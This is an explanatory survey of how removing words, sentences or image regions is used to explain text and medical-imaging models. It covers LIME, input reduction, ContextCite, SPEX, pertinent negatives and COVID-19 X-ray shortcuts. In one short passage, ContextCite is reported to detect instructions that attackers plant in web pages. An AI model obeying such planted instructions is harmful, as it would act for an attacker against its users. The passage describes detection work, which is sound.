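Jain and colleagues write that words are easy to remove from a sentence, unlike objects from an image. Deleting a word leaves only ordinary words, so it avoids the false edges that a black patch adds to an image. But the remaining words form a new text, with no sign that a word is missing. Deleting "not" from "not bad film" leaves "bad film", a normal review with the opposite meaning, and a good model should give it a low score for positive sentiment. A reader who knew only that a word was missing before "bad" would be less certain of the review's meaning, since that word could be "not", "very" or "a".

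Deletion can also leave broken English, such as "not film", and it shifts every later word to an earlier position. Researchers have therefore tried several other ways to remove words.

### What the model receives

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each word of "not bad film" is one token and an analyst wants to remove "not".

| Method | What the model receives |
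|---|---|
| deletion | "bad film", with "bad" now in first position |
| mask token | a marker for a hidden word, then "bad film" |
| unknown-word token | a marker for a word outside the vocabulary, then "bad film" |
| zero embedding | zeros in place of the numbers that represent "not", then "bad film" |
| attention masking | all three tokens, but the other two can take no information from "not" |
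| likely substitutes | several complete reviews, such as "very bad film", whose outputs the analyst averages |

Only deletion changes the positions of "bad" and "film". Attention masking works much like token dropping in a vision transformer.

How a model responds to the markers depends on its training. BERT, an early transformer for text, learned by predicting words replaced by the mask token, so it saw that token many times. A sentiment classifier built from BERT then trains on complete reviews, which never contain it. Sridhar and colleagues replaced each word removed from the input of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the string "UNKWORDS" instead of a special token, and the model showed missingness bias on medical exam questions.

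*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared all of these methods except the unknown-word token. The researchers trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, from ten random starts each on two tasks. The first, SST-2, is to classify a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. The second, SNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. Every method removed the same tokens, so the researchers attributed differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar each method made the text.

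Attention masking and the mask token did best. Deletion was up to 4.7 percentage points worse than attention masking for RoBERTa on SST-2, and zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT. Averaging over likely substitutes was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. So deletion is not a neutral way to remove words from these models. It shifts the positions of later words, but that can't be the only problem, because zero embeddings leave every position unchanged and still did badly.

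### Scoring words by erasing them

In 2016, Li and colleagues used word erasure to compare three networks that rated film reviews on a five-point scale. The first was a plain recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and updates an internal memory. The second was an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what the memory keeps, and the third was an LSTM that reads in both directions. Erasing "greatest" gave average importance scores of 0.7 for the plain network, 5.6 for the LSTM and 9.5 for the two-way LSTM. Li and colleagues concluded that the two-way LSTM was the most sensitive to words that express sentiment.

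This comparison is less clear because the score measures the relative change in the loss, −log(probability of the correct label). If erasing a word lowers that probability from 0.99 to 0.90, the loss rises from 0.010 to 0.105 and the word scores about 9.5. If another model's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.40, the word scores only 0.8, even though the drop is more than twice as large. Some of the two-way LSTM's high scores may therefore reflect greater confidence in its original answers.

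Some of the words that misled the bidirectional LSTM were sentiment words that only described the plot, such as "shame" in a review of a film that "evokes shame". Others appeared in statements about what ought to have happened, such as "i should be enjoying this". A developer could use these patterns to write test sentences for a newer model.

Li and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal would change a label. Trying every combination takes too long, so they trained a second network to decide which words to erase. If erasing a set of words D changed the label, the network received a reward of 1/|D|, which is 0.5 for two words and 0.1 for ten. On hotel reviews, the erased words were often phrases about the aspect being rated, such as the room or the price. But the bidirectional LSTM predicted room ratings correctly only 30% of the time on a five-point scale, so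 even a perfect explanation of those predictions would describe a poor model.

### What LIME's weights mean for text

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) calculates LIME's weights for models simple enough to check by hand. By default, LIME's text software builds 5,000 samples and deletes every occurrence of each word it removes. If "good" appears ten times, its weight therefore can't show which occurrence mattered.

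If a model outputs 1 when one particular word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives that word a weight of 1 and the others 0, apart from sampling noise. If it needs p words together, their formulas imply that for a long text and a wide kernel each of those words gets about

6 / ((p + 1)(p + 2)),

which is 1 for one word, 0.5 for two and 0.3 for three. Every other word gets a weight near zero.

The weights for a sum of models are the sums of their weights, so the same formula covers more complicated rules. One of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples outputs 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or contains both "about" and "everything". With a 1 for each word present and a 0 for each word absent, this rule is

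food + about × everything − food × about × everything.

"Food" therefore gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and each of the other two words gets 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The Shapley values are similar, at 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17.

They also studied linear models that use TF-IDF, a common way to represent a document before neural networks took over. Each word gets a number equal to its count in the document times a measure of its rarity in the whole collection, and the software then rescales the list of numbers to have length 1. For these models LIME's weight is about

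1.36 × the word's coefficient × its TF-IDF value.

The factor would be 1 without the rescaling. If a document has two words with equal values, each value is 0.71, and deleting one word raises the other to 1. So deleting a word can change the values of the remaining words even when a model ignores word order.

These results are reassuring about simple models, but they depend on the kernel width. In one example, the word "came" had a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive weight above 0.2, and the default is 0.25. The formulas also don't cover neural networks that read words in order, where deleting words can produce strange inputs.

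### Confident predictions from meaningless fragments

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) removed the least important words instead of the most important ones. Their procedure, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the word that seems to matter least and recalculates the importance of the rest, for as long as the prediction stays the same. To save time, they estimated importance from the gradient. They also explored several orders of deletion at once to find the shortest input that kept the same prediction.

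Input reduction can remove the words one would expect to be important without changing the model's answer. In one case, a model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about the inventor. Input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", but the model still gave the correct answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The researchers reduced questions about paragraphs (the SQuAD data set), questions about pictures (VQA), and the second sentence of each SNLI pair, often to only one or two words.

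They then asked crowd workers to do the same tasks with the full and the reduced texts.

| Task | Human accuracy, full text | Human accuracy, reduced text |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1 score) | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| VQA | 76.1% | 40.6% |

The models' accuracy stayed the same by design. Feng and colleagues conclude that the reduced texts contain too little information to support any label. That is convincing for questions reduced to words like "did", but less so for SNLI, where people averaged 47% over the three labels and guessing would give 33%. The paragraph about Tesla also stayed intact, and if a paragraph mentions only one thing that somebody paid for, a model might find it without reading the question closely. In that case, input reduction has found a real shortcut in the model rather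 than an error caused by the removal.

A heat map for the full question shows only the effect of removing each word on its own, so it would have missed much of this behaviour. In a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, the first word removed was "Broncos". The paragraph named two teams, so no one could answer the question without that word, but the model's answer and confidence hardly changed. In another question, removing just one word changed "advertisement" from the most important remaining word to the least important.

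Feng and colleagues attribute the fragments to the models' overconfidence. They trained the models further to spread probability over many answers when given a reduced text. Accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed, and the average length of a reduced SQuAD question rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words. For SNLI it rose only from 1.5 to 2.2 words, so the models still made the same predictions from very short fragments.

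The models in that study date from 2017, but Hase and colleagues later found similar behaviour in BERT. They kept between 5% and 50% of the tokens in SNLI examples and searched random subsets for the one that gave the original label the highest probability. On average, BERT was 1.5 percentage points more confident with the best subsets than with the complete text.

### Averaging over likely words

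Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, applied conditional draws to text. They replace a token with each word that could plausibly appear in its place and average the classifier's outputs, weighted by BERT's estimate of each word's likelihood. They compare the log-odds of this average with that of the original prediction.

For example, a classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a positive probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with the padding token, which normally fills up short texts, lowered the probability to 0.890, making the comma look important. Replacing it with "a" gave 0.977. Replacing it with "not" gave 0.457, but BERT gave "not" a likelihood of only 0.002 in that position, so it lowers the average weighted by likelihood by about 0.001. Averaging over substitutes therefore gives the comma little importance,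 which is correct.

Kim and colleagues took 100 sentences from SST-2 in which people had tagged the positive words, and checked how many of those words were among each sentence's ten highest-scoring tokens. The share was 72% with averaging and 64% with the padding token. In another test, they replaced the highest-scoring tokens with words drawn from BERT and measured the area under the falling probability curve, where lower is better. Averaging scored 0.497, the unknown-word token 0.517 and the padding token 0.528. Averaging's advantage in this second test is small, and the test used the same kind of substitute words as averaging does.

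The average includes the original word, which creates a problem like the one with the inpainter that completed the freight car. In a review that says "two thumbs up", BERT would probably give "up" a probability close to 1. The method would then mostly replace the word with itself, and its score would be close to zero even if the classifier relied on it. The scores also depend on how well BERT predicts words in the kind of text being classified. Training BERT further on film reviews changed the score of "film" in one sentence from 0.256 to 0.007, although the classifier was the same.

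Full averaging runs the classifier 30,522 times per token, once for each entry in BERT's vocabulary. Ignoring words with a likelihood below 0.00001 cut this to an average of 791 runs with almost identical scores, and raising the threshold to 0.001 cut it to 33. A 20-token sentence would still need about 15,800 runs at the lower threshold and 660 at the higher one.

Hase and colleagues ranked averaging among the worst methods, but they removed up to 80% of the tokens, while Kim and colleagues scored one token at a time. When most of a review is missing, BERT may fill it with a clear opinion absent from the original. Kim and colleagues anticipated this problem and stopped their own replacement test at 20% of the tokens. They also left out the mask token because their classifiers had not been trained on it. Hase and colleagues, however, found it to be one of the two best methods for BERT and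 RoBERTa, possibly because both models had been trained with it before they were trained as classifiers.

### Training on ablated text

Hase and colleagues object to scores computed from unfamiliar text because the scores depend on things that users don't expect an explanation to reflect. They accept that if replacing a word with the mask token changes a trained model's output, there is no ambiguity about what caused the change. One could still object that unfamiliar text isn't a problem, because the change is how the model behaves and there is nothing further to explain.

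Their example is a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To score a word, an analyst replaces it with the mask token, so every score depends on the classifier's output for that token. Because the token never appeared in the dictionary, this output depends largely on the model's random starting weights and training settings, and a second classifier trained on the same words could give different scores. The scores are therefore not a record of what the classifier learned from the dictionary.

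Their remedy adds an ablated copy of every text to the training data. Each copy keeps the original label but only 5% to 50% of its tokens, so the model learns to estimate the label from the remaining words. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six data sets, while accuracy on ablated texts rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between removal methods almost disappeared. As with image networks, though, the explanation describes the retrained model, not the original.

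Training also changed how well different explanations appeared to work. Hase and colleagues used a keep-only test and measured by how many percentage points the model's confidence in its original label fell. Each method could make about 1,000 passes through the model. Parallel local search starts from ten random subsets of the tokens and makes small changes to each, accepting only those that improve the result.

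| Method, on SNLI | Drop in confidence, ordinary BERT | Drop in confidence, BERT trained on ablated text |
|---|---|---|
| integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| best of many random subsets | −1.5 | 15.4 |
| parallel local search | −1.7 | 14.2 |

A negative drop means the model was more confident on the fragment than on the full text. Negative drops disappeared after training on ablated text, which suggests that the ordinary model's confidence in fragments came partly from their unfamiliarity.

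Random search beat LIME in nine of ten such comparisons across five data sets. The test favors both search methods, because they choose subsets by the same measure used to score them, while LIME is designed to predict the effects of many different removals. Searching directly is the better choice for an analyst who wants a short fragment that preserves the prediction.

### Which sentences led to an answer

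People debugging a large language model often want to know which part of a long input produced a particular statement. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) studies models that answer questions using supplied documents, such as news articles. It usually treats each sentence of those documents as a feature, and it measures the probability of the answer that the model has already given.

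A sentence that led to an answer need not support it. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false statement, a search for supporting evidence may find nothing, whereas an ablation should point to the misread sentence. ContextCite looks for it in five steps:

1. Record the model's answer and split the documents into d sentences.
2. Draw n random masks, in which each sentence has an equal chance of being present or absent.
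3. For each mask, delete the absent sentences and calculate the probability that the model would give the recorded answer. This is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
4. Convert each probability p to log(p/(1 − p)).
5. Use lasso to fit a linear formula that predicts these values from the masks. The weight of each sentence is its score.

The fourth step is needed because the probability of a long answer is tiny. If an answer has 50 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.005. A linear formula could easily predict a negative value, which is impossible for a probability. The converted value, about −5.3 in this example, has no lower limit.

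In an example about the weather in Antarctica, ContextCite used only 32 masks for documents with 98 sentences. Removing each sentence separately would have taken 98 runs. Thirty-two results normally can't determine 98 weights, but lasso sets most weights to zero, and only two sentences had much effect on this answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that such sparsity was common in news summaries and in questions about encyclopedia articles, with few sentences changing an answer's probability by a factor of two or more, even in long documents.

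Each run scores an existing answer, so the model doesn't have to write a new one for every mask. But the method needs the probabilities of specified tokens, so it cannot work through an interface that returns only text.

The ContextCite paper tested its method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three data sets, using the small language models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. The test removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured the fall in the answer's log-probability. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on removing one sentence at a time, gradients, semantic similarity and attention weights. Attention came close for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini. Both ContextCite and the test delete sentences, so the comparison can't show whether deletion itself distorted the answers.

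The researchers also tried three practical uses:

- **Checking answers.** Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when it saw only the highest-scoring sentences instead of all the documents.
- **Shortening the input.** Its answers improved when the researchers kept only those sentences and asked the question again.
- **Finding planted instructions.** Attackers can hide instructions to a model in a web page. ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time.

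### Repeated facts and broken references

Deleting whole sentences avoids most broken grammar, but it can change the meaning of the remaining sentences. If a document reads "The mayor met the treasurer. She resigned on Monday", deleting the first sentence leaves "she" with no one to refer to. The model's answer then loses support from both sentences, even though the analyst removed only one.

If two articles both contain the answer, removing only one leaves the other, so each scores zero, like the features in the "or" model. Random masks do better because some remove both articles.

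This advantage disappears when many articles repeat the fact. If ten do, only one random mask in 1,024 removes them all, and there is about a 97% chance that none of 32 masks will. All ten articles would then score about zero. A user might conclude that the model answered from what it had learned in training, when it could have relied on the articles. An analyst can guard against this by grouping articles that contain the same fact and removing them together.

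The same difficulty arises if the features are steps in a model's written reasoning. Suppose a model writes "12 × 4 = 48", then "48 + 2 = 50", and answers 50. Deleting the first line leaves 48 in the second, so the probability of the answer may hardly change. To test whether the model needed the first line, the analyst would have to delete it and let the model write the later steps again. That takes much more computation than scoring a fixed answer, and it measures something different, since the model may reach 50 by another route.

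### Finding words and documents that work together

ContextCite gives each sentence a separate weight, so it can't represent cases where either of two articles is enough for an answer, or where the answer needs facts from both. *SPEX* (2025) looks for such interactions among more than 1,000 features. Testing every interaction separately is impractical, because 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

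SPEX uses a Fourier decomposition, which writes the model's output as a sum of separate contributions from single features and groups of features. For "not bad film", let n be 1 if "not" is present and −1 if it is absent, and define b in the same way for "bad". The four outputs given earlier then follow exactly from

f = 0.45 + 0.15n + 0b + 0.20nb.

With both words present, the formula gives 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.8. With only "bad", it gives 0.45 − 0.15 − 0.20 = 0.1. The largest term after the constant is for the pair, so the formula shows the interaction that the separate scores did not show.

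With 1,000 features, the full formula has 2^1000 terms. SPEX assumes that only a few of them matter and uses mathematics from channel coding, the study of sending messages reliably over noisy connections, to choose masks in advance that let it recover those few. On three data sets, covering sentiment and two kinds of question answering, SPEX predicted the outputs of ablated inputs better than the other methods tested. It can fail if many interactions matter at once, and it may still need too many runs when the model is slow or expensive.

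*ProxySPEX* (2025) needed only about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX by fitting boosted decision trees to the model's outputs on ablated inputs, then extracting the interactions from the trees. Trees suit this task because a single branch can test several features in turn. ProxySPEX also predicted the model's outputs about 20% more faithfully than methods that score each feature separately.

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that researchers have tested SPEX on only a few data sets. It also questions a comparison with human annotations on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several documents. The annotators marked the supporting facts as a list of words, whereas SPEX reports which words act together. For "not bad film", the list could contain both "not" and "bad" without showing that "not" reverses "bad", so agreement with the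 list would not confirm the interaction.

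## Removing regions from medical images

Doctors can often point to the part of a scan that should decide a diagnosis, so medical images are well suited to testing models by removal. Suppose a classifier reports pneumonia on a chest X-ray. An analyst can cover the cloudy area in the lung and run the classifier again, then restore it and cover the letter "L" or "R" that marks the patient's left or right side. If only covering the letter changes the output, the classifier has probably learned to recognise how a hospital marks its X-rays instead of the disease.

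The difficulty is that the usual replacements have medical meanings of their own.

### What black means in a scan

An X-ray image records how much radiation passed through the body. Air stops very little radiation and looks black, while bone stops much more and looks white. Fluid or inflamed tissue in the lungs appears as a pale haze. A black patch over a lung therefore looks like air, which is what a healthy lung mostly contains.

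DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found evidence in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that image networks can pick up this difference. They trained generative networks to turn X-rays of people without COVID-19 into images resembling those of people with it, and the reverse. The networks made both lungs paler to add signs of the disease and darker to remove them. Blacking out part of a lung may therefore hide evidence of COVID-19 and also add evidence against it. On a healthy lung, the same black patch might look like a sign of collapse, because the air around a collapsed lung forms a dark area with no visible blood vessels.

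The meaning of zero also changes with the type of image:

| Image | What zero usually depicts | What a patch of zeros may add |
|---|---|---|
| chest X-ray | air | an unusually clear lung, or a collapsed one |
| CT scan in its standard units | water | fluid in a lung |
| brain MRI | air around the head, or dense bone | a hole in the brain |
| photograph of the retina | the area outside the camera's round view | a dark spot that resembles bleeding |

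In the standard units for CT, air is −1,000 and water is 0. Software often rescales these values before the model receives them, and some X-ray files store the picture inverted, with zero as white. An analyst needs to know what zero represents in the model's input before setting a region to zero.

Sridhar and colleagues note that some patches in their brain scans are already black. Like the black parts of the killer whale, these patches score zero even if the model relies on their darkness, for example to find the outline of the head.

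Scans also vary less than photographs, so a network trained on chest X-rays may have seen nothing like a black square. But this uniformity also lets the analyst use a better replacement than a black square, which is pixels from the same place in another patient's scan. These would usually show the same part of the body, whereas replacement pixels for the bird photographs could have come from a picture of a kitchen.

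*MedicalPatchNet*, a chest X-ray classifier, scores each patch of the image independently and averages the scores, so a developer can remove a patch without replacing it. If four patches score 3, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 1, and without the first patch it is 1/3. The developer can also read each patch's score directly, including that of a marker in the corner. However, the classifier can't compare distant patches. Doctors judge whether a heart is enlarged partly by its width relative to the chest, and no small patch contains both.

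Even a perfect replacement can't reveal every reason for a diagnosis, since doctors also rely on what they don't find. If a model calls an X-ray normal because the lungs show no haze, the analyst can't test that reason by removing haze.

### Pertinent positives and pertinent negatives

In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) used two terms from medicine and criminology to describe how present and absent features explain a classification. A pertinent positive is a minimal set of present features that is sufficient for the classification. A pertinent negative is a minimal set of features that must stay absent, because adding them would change the classification.

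Their example is a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills. The first three symptoms fit both flu and pneumonia. The absence of sputum and chills makes flu more likely, so sputum and chills are the pertinent negatives.

For an image x, their contrastive explanations method finds the pertinent negative by searching for an addition δ that minimises

c × L(x + δ) + β × sum of |δ_i| + sum of δ_i² + γ × R(x + δ).

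The first term rewards a change of class. L is

max(score of the original class − highest score of any other class, −κ),

with both scores measured on x + δ. Suppose a classifier gives a handwritten 3 a score of 7 for "3" and 4 for "5", so L is 3. If adding a short line changes these scores to 5 and 6, the difference is −1. With κ = 0, L stops at zero, and the search gains nothing by making the image a more convincing 5. A larger κ demands a clearer change.

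The next two terms keep the addition small and confined to a few pixels. At each step, the software shrinks every change by β (0.1 in the experiments) and sets changes smaller than β to zero.

R measures how badly an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images, reproduces the altered image. An autoencoder usually does worse on images unlike its training data, so this term favours realistic additions. The researchers set γ to 100 when they used an autoencoder and to 0 when they didn't.

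For the pertinent positive, δ contains only material already in the image, and the classifier receives δ alone:

c × max(highest score of any other class − score of the original class, −κ) + β × sum of |δ_i| + sum of δ_i² + γ × R(δ).

This amounts to searching for the smallest set of features that passes a keep-only test when all other features are set to zero. The pertinent negative does not correspond to any output f(S), because it involves adding something new to the image, while f(S) is computed only by removing parts of the original.

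On handwritten digits, where black is the background, the results are easy to check by eye. Adding a small horizontal line near the top of one 3 made the classifier label it a 5, and another line made it label a 4 as a 9. The pertinent positives were sometimes much smaller than a person would expect. Without the autoencoder, a small part of the tail was enough for the classifier to recognise a 2. The autoencoder produced thicker, more complete strokes, which Dhurandhar and colleagues consider easier to interpret. But the classifier could recognise the digits without the extra strokes, so the explanations produced without the autoencoder described more accurately what it required.

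The definition of a pertinent positive also doesn't rule out an empty one. If the classifier already gives a blank image the original class by a margin of at least κ, then with γ = 0 the best solution is δ = 0, which is empty. A classifier has to assign a blank image to some class, so with κ = 0 the pertinent positive is empty for every image of that class.

Using black to represent no signal is again a problem when the method is applied to X-rays, because the search for a pertinent negative can then only brighten pixels. It could find that making a lung look hazier would change the diagnosis, but it could not test the effect of making the lung look darker, as in a collapse. For colour images, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most typical pixel value as no signal and any move away from it as an addition. That would allow changes in both directions, though a typical grey in a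 chest X-ray still depicts some kind of tissue.

### The autism experiment

Dhurandhar and colleagues also applied their method to a model that classified people as autistic or neurotypical. The model's input was a table of correlations rather than a picture of a brain, though later papers have described this as an experiment on radiology images.

The data came from ABIDE I, a public collection of functional MRI recordings, which track activity across the brain over time. The subjects, 147 with autism and 146 without, were right-handed males with an average age of 16.5, scanned at rest. The researchers divided each brain into 200 regions, averaged the activity within each region, and calculated the correlation between every pair of regions. This gave a 200 × 200 matrix for each person, with 19,900 distinct pairs. Each feature was the strength of one connection. Because the researchers considered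 only positive correlations, zero meant that two regions showed no positive correlation.

Here too, zero can be a finding rather than missing information. Researchers have reported unusually weak connections in autism, among other differences, so setting a connection to zero could add a sign of the condition.

Dhurandhar and colleagues examined ten people, five from each predicted class. For four of the five people the model classified as autistic, the pertinent positives mostly involved the visual network, a group of regions that process sight. For all five, the pertinent negatives mostly involved the default mode network, which is most active at rest. The pattern was reversed for the five people classified as typical. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that autism involves weak connections in the default mode network and strong ones in the visual network, which agrees with earlier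 studies.

This is weak evidence about autism. The model's accuracy was 61.17% on people left out of its training, compared with 50.2% for always predicting "autistic". Some of the shares behind the pattern were also small. For example, in the people classified as typical, the default mode network accounted for just over a quarter of the pertinent positives, and it covers a large part of the cortex anyway.

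The reversal may follow from the design of the model. Dhurandhar and colleagues describe it as a single-layer network, which usually means that its score is a weighted sum of the inputs. In such a model, keeping the connections with the largest weights towards "autistic" is the most efficient way to justify that label, and strengthening them is the most efficient way to overturn the label "typical". The same connections would then appear as pertinent positives in one group and pertinent negatives in the other, regardless of what is true about autism.

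The researchers report that the pertinent positives kept the original class, and the pertinent negatives changed it, in 100% of cases across their three data sets. The search accepts only results that meet these conditions, so the 100% figure means that the search always succeeded, but the reasons it found may not be the only ones or the best ones.

*Explainable AI for Autism Diagnosis* (2024) reports 98.2% accuracy on a preprocessed version of ABIDE and highlights brain regions that agree with earlier studies. It favours gradient-based explanations, after a test that removed features and retrained the model. A jump from 61% to 98% on data from the same collection needs independent confirmation before the highlighted regions can support conclusions about the brain.

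### Lesion edges in photographs of the retina

Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from colour photographs of the back of the eye. They used a black image as the baseline. In the photograph they show, a few small areas that seem to be lesions received most of the attribution. The edges of the lesions scored positive and their interiors negative, so they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary.

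A negative score for the inside of a lesion does not necessarily mean that the inside counted as evidence against the disease, because the sign can depend on the baseline. Suppose a simple detector finds dark spots by subtracting the brightness inside a spot from the brightness around it. For a spot with brightness 40 surrounded by 100, the output is 60. With a black baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives the surroundings +100 and the interior −40. With a white baseline of 255, it gives the surroundings −155 and the interior +215. Both pairs add up to 60.

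The black baseline lowers the interior's score because the interior is brighter than black, not because the detector ignores it or treats it as evidence of health. If the lesions in the photograph were dark, the same effect could have produced the pattern that Sundararajan and colleagues saw. They checked that the highlighted areas matched lesions visible to a person, but one photograph and one baseline can't show whether the network's output depends on the edge, the interior or the contrast between them. Darkening and brightening the interior in separate runs would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

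### How heatmaps changed doctors' grading

A map can also affect patients through the doctor who reads it. Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, with ten eye doctors and 1,796 retinal photographs from 1,612 people with diabetes. The doctors graded the photographs unaided, with a model's predicted grades, or with both the predicted grades and an integrated gradients heatmap. The researchers compared the doctors' grades with grades that specialists had agreed on.

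| Condition | Moderate or worse disease correctly found | Patients below that level correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| unaided | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| with the model's grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| with grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Most of the benefit came from the grades. Adding heatmaps improved accuracy for patients with retinopathy but reduced it for patients without the disease (P = 0.006). At the rates in the table, if 100 of 1,000 patients had moderate or worse disease, adding the heatmap to the grades would lead to about one more detected case and about five more false alarms. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the averages, so they show the trade-off only roughly.

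One possible reason for the harm is that software usually scales each heatmap to its own highest values, so even the heatmap of a healthy eye has some bright spots. A doctor who assumes that a highlighted area is abnormal could then see disease where there is none.

The heatmaps did help in particular cases. *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), a version of the study's abstract on Google's site, describes nine doctors and 1,804 images, so its figures aren't exactly comparable with those above. Among patients with the disease, the doctors chose the correct grade out of five 47.5% of the time unaided, 56.9% with the model's grades and 61.5% with the heatmap as well. The model alone scored 57.5%. The heatmaps helped most when the model was uncertain about a diseased eye, when the photograph was poor, and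 when advanced disease had features that doctors often missed, such as scars from laser treatment.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018), Google's announcement of the research, reports the gains in accuracy and confidence but not the loss among patients without retinopathy. A hospital that screens mostly healthy people would need to know about that loss.

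The doctors also graded more slowly with assistance, but they sped up with practice, and did so most when they had heatmaps. These measurements don't test whether the heatmaps correctly described the network. A heatmap that misdescribed it could still help a doctor by drawing attention to the right area.

### COVID-19 detectors and the letters on the film

The study by DeGrave and colleagues (preprint 2020, journal version 2021) is the clearest medical case for testing by removal. Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. The positive and negative training images usually came from different places, so a network could tell them apart by any difference between the places.

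DeGrave and colleagues recreated these conditions. Their first data set combined 112,120 negative X-rays from one American hospital with 408 positive ones, gathered mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites. The second combined 96,270 negative X-rays from a hospital in Valencia with 1,596 positive ones from several hospitals in the same region. Networks trained on the first set did well on new images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the second set failed in the same way on the first, even though the second set came from a single region.

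The researchers ruled out some less worrying explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, as did models tested only on positive X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so infected patients with clear lungs did not fully explain the failure.

They then used expected gradients, with images of people without COVID-19 as the baselines, to see which pixels mattered. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters marking left and right, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. To check whether the letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. They also moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images. For comparison, they replaced 1,000 random patches of the same size.

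| Change to one image | Change in log-odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| positive image receives the negative image's letter | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| negative image receives the positive image's letter | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| shoulders in a negative image move to the top corners | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

The counts in the last column follow from the p-values in the paper. A rise of 13.85 in the log-odds multiplies the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million, so a letter on the film could affect the prediction more than almost anything in the lungs.

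Swapping the letter is a better experiment than covering it with black. Each image still has an ordinary letter, and the random patches show how much pasting any foreign piece into the image changes the output. The swap tests whether the network responds to the letter's style, not whether it needs a letter. The main limitation is that the figures describe individual images, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in others.

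DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. The half that disappeared at new hospitals came from shortcuts, and part of the remaining half may have come from them too. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had entered the chest from the front or the back, just as well in images from new hospitals. If either is linked to COVID-19 at both the original and the new hospitals, a network can use it and still pass a test on outside data.

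According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, the problem isn't limited to COVID-19 or to one kind of network, and adding more data doesn't necessarily solve it.

Some shortcuts are properties of the whole image, not of any one region. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers built to detect one such property, such as sharpness. If a classifier of this kind can separate positive from negative X-rays better than chance, the property predicts the label. Sharpness and contrast both did so in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in three collections curated by medical professionals. Covering regions one at a time would be a poor way to find such a shortcut, because every remaining region still has the same sharpness. The analyst would have to sharpen or blur the whole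 image and compare the outputs.

### Why agreement with radiologists isn't enough

Researchers often judge a map by comparing it with the area a radiologist would mark. Saporta and colleagues did this for chest X-rays in 2022, and *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* follows their procedure. The software keeps the strongest part of the map, turns it into a solid shape, and measures the overlap with the radiologist's outline:

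intersection over union = area in both shapes / area in at least one.

If the map's shape covers 40 squares, the radiologist's covers 60, and they share 20, the shared area divided by the combined area is 20/80, or 0.25. Two further measures distinguish area the map misses from area it wrongly includes. The map covers 20/60 of the radiologist's area, and 20/40 of the map's shape lies inside the radiologist's outline. All three figures depend on the cut-off the software uses to select the strongest part of the map.

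The outline itself can be uncertain. For *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice*, four radiologists marked fractured vertebrae on 27 X-rays, and an algorithm merged their drawings into one reference. Other comparisons require much less precision. *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* measures how much a map overlaps with the entire lungs, and that overlap could be high even if the map highlights no sign of disease.

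But even a perfect outline shows only where the disease is. It doesn't show what the model used.

| The model relies on | The map highlights | Agreement with the radiologist | Correct about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| the lesion | the lesion | high | yes |
| the letter on the film | the lesion | high | no |
| the letter on the film | the letter | low | yes |
| the lesion | the letter | low | no |

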